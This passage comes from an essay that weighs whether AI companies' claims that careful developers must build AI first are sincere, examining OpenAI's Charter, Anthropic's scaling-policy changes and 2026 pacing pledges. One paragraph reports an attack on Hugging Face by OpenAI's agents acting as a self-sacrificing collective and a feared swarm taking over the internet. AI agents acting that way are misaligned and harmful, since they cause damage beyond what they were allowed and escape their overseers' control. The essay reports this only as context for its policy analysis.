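Ben Goertzel, who once proposed an AI nanny to guard humanity, offers a psychological explanation in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). He finds much of what Amodei and other worried AI builders say reasonable, but thinks their sincere worry is mixed with "crass self-interest" and elitism.

His explanation is that evolution gave people both selfish motives and motives that serve their group, which often conflict. In small bands of nomads, what was good for the person was usually good for the group too. In a society of millions this is less often true, so people repress some of their motives and hide others. To avoid the pain of this conflict, they tell themselves that they balance the two kinds of motive much better than they do. The reasons a person gives for his conduct may therefore be the ones he needs to believe.

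Goertzel's account could apply to the necessity claim, since a founder who wants both to win and to be good will like the theory that winning is how he can do good. But the account applies to nearly everyone, including Goertzel, as he acknowledges when he admits that grandiosity has overtaken him more than once. It would be just as true of a founder whose rivals really were reckless, so it cannot show whether Amodei is wrong about his rivals. Goertzel has also spent decades trying to build AGI, and by his own theory his reasons for doubting a competitor deserve the same suspicion.

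His most useful point is about the lead form. He thinks competitive pressure makes any person, company or country self-protective and grandiose, so he doubts that getting AGI into the right hands would solve the problem. If he is right, a company that was careful when it entered the race may not be careful by the end of it.

### Whether the warnings are a corporate plot

Some sceptics think the companies building AI do not fear it at all. Alexander (2026) describes three versions of this theory in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. In one, companies call AI dangerous to make it seem powerful, and therefore useful to customers. In another, they want to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which companies seek rules that would leave the market to a few large firms. Quartz made a milder criticism, describing one of Amodei's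 essays on AI risk as partly "a positioning statement".

Alexander thinks all three versions are clearly false. His first argument is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also cites Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so he is not a perfect example of an outsider, but he left in order to warn people. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried, so owning an AI company evidently doesn't lead everyone to warn about AI.

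People who resigned provide further evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon denied that his post was a "marketing stunt", and he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but accusing the company of gambling with people's lives would be unlikely to raise their price.

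Alexander's second argument is that company leaders had the same fears before they had companies. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about the risk from superintelligence. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which safety would suffer. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that might eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, kept returning to the question "How do we win?"

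Alexander argues that it would be "incredibly dumb" for a company to invent a danger to improve its sales. Sanders's bill supports him, because such a company would not want a senator to propose banning its future products.

Alexander's evidence is good enough to reject the theory that the companies' fear is fake, but it supports the necessity claim much less. The survey figures he cites concern how dangerous AI is and how much safety research it needs, not whether careful companies should build AGI. Many people outside the companies agree with the builders about the danger but disagree about what to do. Bengio, for example, is trying to develop an AI that does not act in the world, and Kokotajlo and Coxon left the companies.

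The historical evidence has a similar gap. Amodei feared AI's dangers before his company existed, but in 2017 the remedy he promoted was cooperation between AI developers. Altman feared superhuman AI before he had an AI company, but his 2015 email telling Musk that nobody could stop it also proposed a new AI project. But companies did not invent the necessity claim. Yudkowsky, who had no product to sell, was arguing in 2001 that careful people had to build AI first.

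### Motives and evidence

Karpf and Goertzel both grant that Amodei is sincere, so Alexander's evidence does not rebut them. Sincere people can still reason in their own favour. A manufacturer who comes to fear his product usually loses money, as when a chemist stops selling a pesticide he has come to fear. Someone who accepts the necessity claim avoids this conflict because he thinks the world needs him to make the product he fears. The argument lets him stay in business with a clear conscience, so he has less reason to look for mistakes in it.

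An argument may be sound even if the person making it benefits from it, but that person's word is weaker evidence. In an invented example, an AI executive has a 90% chance of saying that the world needs careful builders if this is true, and an 80% chance if it is false. Someone who began with even odds should move only to 53% after hearing the executive say it. A researcher with nothing to gain has a 60% chance of saying it if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so hearing it from her should move the same listener from even odds to 75%.

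Outsiders can also test many of the premises without relying on anyone's word. They can compare the leading companies' models to see how long a lead lasts, and study whether one company slows down when a competitor does. Amodei has an interest in making a lead sound valuable, but by his own figures American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is a problem for the lead form of the argument whatever his motives.

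## What AI companies promised and what they did

A company that justifies building AI by its own carefulness has to stay careful, which sometimes means slowing down. Several AI companies have stated the conditions under which they would slow down. If the necessity claim is their real reason for building AI, they should do so when those conditions arise, even if they lose money or fall behind competitors. Companies that use the claim only as an excuse for speed will probably change the conditions before they have to act on them.

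A company may have a good reason to change a condition, such as having no reliable way to tell whether a model meets it. A delay with no downside for the company is weak evidence of good faith, and a delay that a government imposes is no evidence of it. Fortune (2026) reported, for example, that by late July 2026 the US government had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

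### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" for the other project.

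Few AI companies have promised anything as bold as OpenAI's pledge to give up the race to a rival. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to AGI. The pledge also covers only a project likely to finish before OpenAI does, so it would never apply if the two were level, even though OpenAI was worried about exactly that kind of close race.

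OpenAI has continued to compete with Anthropic and Google. This doesn't prove that it broke the promise in its 2018 Charter, since no outsider can show that the promise's condition was ever met. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman 2026) listed five principles for OpenAI's work without repeating the Charter clause. Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This improves on the Charter in one respect, because it could apply when rivals are level. But it is a forecast with no trigger, whereas the Charter made a commitment and gave an example of a trigger. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not say whether the 2018 clause still applied.

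### Anthropic and the frontier

Anthropic's best example of restraint comes from before it had a product. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said Anthropic was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to "kick off a race". He thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences", because Anthropic might otherwise have had the success that ChatGPT did. The race began a few months later anyway, and Anthropic may have concluded that acting alone achieves little.

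In a 2022 podcast, Amodei said he didn't think Anthropic should be "racing ahead" or trying to build models much bigger than those of other organisations. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said it outperformed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) describes how this confused users of the forum LessWrong, some of whom believed that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier forward. Some Anthropic employees disputed that the company had broken any promise, and told at least one critic to hold it to its written safety policy instead.

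Claude 3 did not clearly contradict what Amodei had said on the podcast. GPT-4 was a year old by then, and a model can be better than another without being much bigger. But he had not said how anyone could tell whether Anthropic was racing ahead, so the release can't be checked against his statement. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had taken the lead in the race, and in November Amodei accepted that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

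### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's written policy was more definite. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was a set of if-then promises. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safety work fell too far behind. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

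The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic kept its promise to activate stricter safeguards for the relevant models, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had been able to do this alone and "at reasonable costs".

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dropped the promise to pause. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier versions had an escape clause in a footnote, and that Anthropic broadened this clause in the second version. The table shows the change.

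| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If competitors lack similar safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Pause | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, and would argue for government action |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No promise to pause, but Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards and publishes reports on the risk | Anthropic adopts stronger safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead |

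Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had found it much harder than expected to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not show that they could help someone make a weapon. A long laboratory study gave no clearer results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. And some of the safeguards it would need later, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to build.

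An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, makes the argument at greater length. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would "set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic used this form of the necessity claim, that careful developers must stay in the lead, as a reason to withdraw a promise to pause. The company also wrote that such a situation had "not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before having to pause under it.

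Another change is harder to defend. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 sets a much higher threshold, the point at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic no longer promises to publish such a case, though it recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" for safety at that point. It raised the threshold in the same year that, according to Amodei, AI began to speed up AI research drastically.

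Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund also disliked the new policy at first, but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options:

- It could keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind.
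- It could keep the promise and rely on the escape clause, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk from its own models.
- It could drop the promise and explain why.

They prefer the last because they think an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would be expensive.

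This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't help the company pass the test. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing, and that is when Anthropic decided it could not keep one. Anthropic could also have limited its losses by promising to pause for up to two months, whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund suggest other firm commitments, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. They add that if competition really is the obstacle, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

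### Four companies agree to slow down

By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for a way to slow the whole industry, writing that "it would be good for the world to have the option" of slowing or pausing AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules. The letter that employees of frontier companies signed in July similarly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development.

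The attack on Hugging Face, also in July, made the question more urgent. Amodei wrote that OpenAI's agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that other companies, including Anthropic, had had less severe incidents, and that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

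He published this warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the other leading companies responded the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but he wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right". Early in the afternoon Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. In the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction "correct for meeting this critical moment", but said the details needed work.

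Agreeing committed them to little, because they had not settled what "slow" meant. Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The second step required cooperation from other companies, and the third from other countries. Even then, Amodei thought democracies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He was proposing much the same test of conduct, although he also argued that slowing down would let America's adversaries catch up.

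Four days later, *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) offered a commercial explanation, suggesting that spending billions on a race for the biggest models might not be the best sales pitch. Both this explanation and the safety concerns could be true, since a company losing enthusiasm for an expensive race could have commercial and safety reasons to welcome a slower one.

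### The releases that followed

The companies kept releasing models. On 28 September rahulxyz complained that after everyone had agreed to pace the frontier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, all apparently better than their predecessors. The same chief executives had signed a statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI, and he wrote that they had since "stepped on the gas". He recommended ignoring what AI companies say about risk.

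The September releases are weak evidence for this. Companies usually finish most of a model's training before the month of its release, so these releases mainly reflect decisions made before the essay. Amodei had also written that progress would "still seem fast". But if a company can release better models every few weeks and still say that it is pacing, outsiders cannot tell when it breaks the pledge. Leicht (2026) argues more generally in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing is easy to support because nobody knows what it means or how to carry it out.

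The longer pattern is stronger evidence. More than three years passed between the 2023 statement and the first voluntary delay that Anthropic called pacing. Amodei's view that 2023's models were too weak to justify a slowdown is consistent with his support for one in 2026, but it also means that at each earlier stage the right time to slow down was still to come.

In October Anthropic told investors that it would pace its development only if the whole industry did. In a roadmap published on 19 October, it said that policies against releasing dangerous models might also need to address the speed of research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it plans to produce a framework for this by mid-January.

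### Anthropic delays a model

Anthropic then slowed down on its own after all, postponing pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei announced the decision on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

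He also announced that Anthropic was putting general releases of new advanced models on hold so that its safeguards could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the delay as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months, and more than 100 others were to follow, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

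The AI Futures Project modelled how much time these measures would gain. Lifland reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. If its researchers find a better training method in December, for example, the model they start training in January can use it, so the company recovers much of the lost time.

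The 14-day wait sounds smaller but would have more effect if Anthropic kept it up, because it would apply to successive models. Amodei wants governments to require all frontier companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also written for the AI Futures Project, proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

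| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Cap of 15% on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year |

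These estimates come from one group's model, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. They also don't account for what Anthropic does with the time. If it uses the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing the model, the delay could be worth far more than 2 or 3 days.

### How the two sides read the record

Amodei presents the six-week delay as a real sacrifice, calling it "very substantial" in such a close race, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the delay defends the company's refusal to go further. He argues that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does. On this reading, Anthropic is consistent with the necessity claim when it asks everyone to slow down, slows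 a little itself, and stays in the race.

Another commenter suggested a different explanation, that Anthropic may simply have finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of their training anyway. A third replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a blatant deception. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much damage, although many other things affect a share price on any one day. Anthropic also faced public criticism. More than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and Jacob Coxon was one of the speakers.

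Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes forces it to act. He objects more to Anthropic's strategy of racing to superintelligence to raise the industry's standards, because this leads others to race as well. That criticism could hold even if the company were entirely sincere.

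The withdrawal of the promise to pause fits both readings. A company that wanted an excuse would have dropped the promise to avoid having to stop, while one that believed the lead form of the argument would have dropped it to avoid giving the lead to someone worse. The short November delay also fits both. If it sets Anthropic back by only a few days, it is an easy way to look responsible, but a sincere company that feared falling behind would also keep the delay short.

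Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed training even though its policy no longer implied that it would pause. This counts in its favour, as does moving more than 100 people away from building models, which is expensive and hard to explain as publicity. It counts against the company that it weakened its threshold for automated research shortly before automated research became its chief executive's main worry. In February, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. The November delay showed that this was too strong, because a company could slow down at least a little on its own.

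There is less evidence that OpenAI has acted on its promises. Its Charter clause has never visibly affected its conduct, and the wording Altman published in 2026 commits it to less. Postponing its share sale could be a real sacrifice, but a company can have many reasons to stay private.

### What would settle it

Some evidence will come in January 2027, when Anthropic decides whether to extend the delay. It can do so if it is dissatisfied with its progress, but so far Anthropic itself judges that progress. The decision would be more informative if Anthropic published what it had hoped to achieve in the six weeks and let the outside evaluators report whether it succeeded. The framework on the pace of research is due the same month. If it contains measurable conditions for slowing down, people can check whether Anthropic changes them when a model is close to meeting them.

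Larsen and Dean's proposal would make this kind of checking easier. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power on research to make AI more capable and reduces this to 19%, with most of the difference going to customers. A company that said it was slowing down while its research share stayed at 64% would need to explain why. The disclosures would also show whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had acted on the essay that their leaders praised.

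Anthropic's behaviour will remain hard to interpret when it is behind. If OpenAI releases a much better model in February and Anthropic abandons its 14-day wait to catch up, critics will see an excuse and supporters will see a careful company trying to stay relevant. Its behaviour should be easier to interpret when it is ahead. According to the lead form of the claim, a lead is valuable because a careful company can use the time to work on safety, and Anthropic's own policy calls for stronger safeguards when it has a clear lead. If it is several months ahead and uses the time to make its models safer, it will have acted on its stated reasons and made a real sacrifice to do so. Fear of a less careful rival will not explain a decision to use that time to get further ahead instead.
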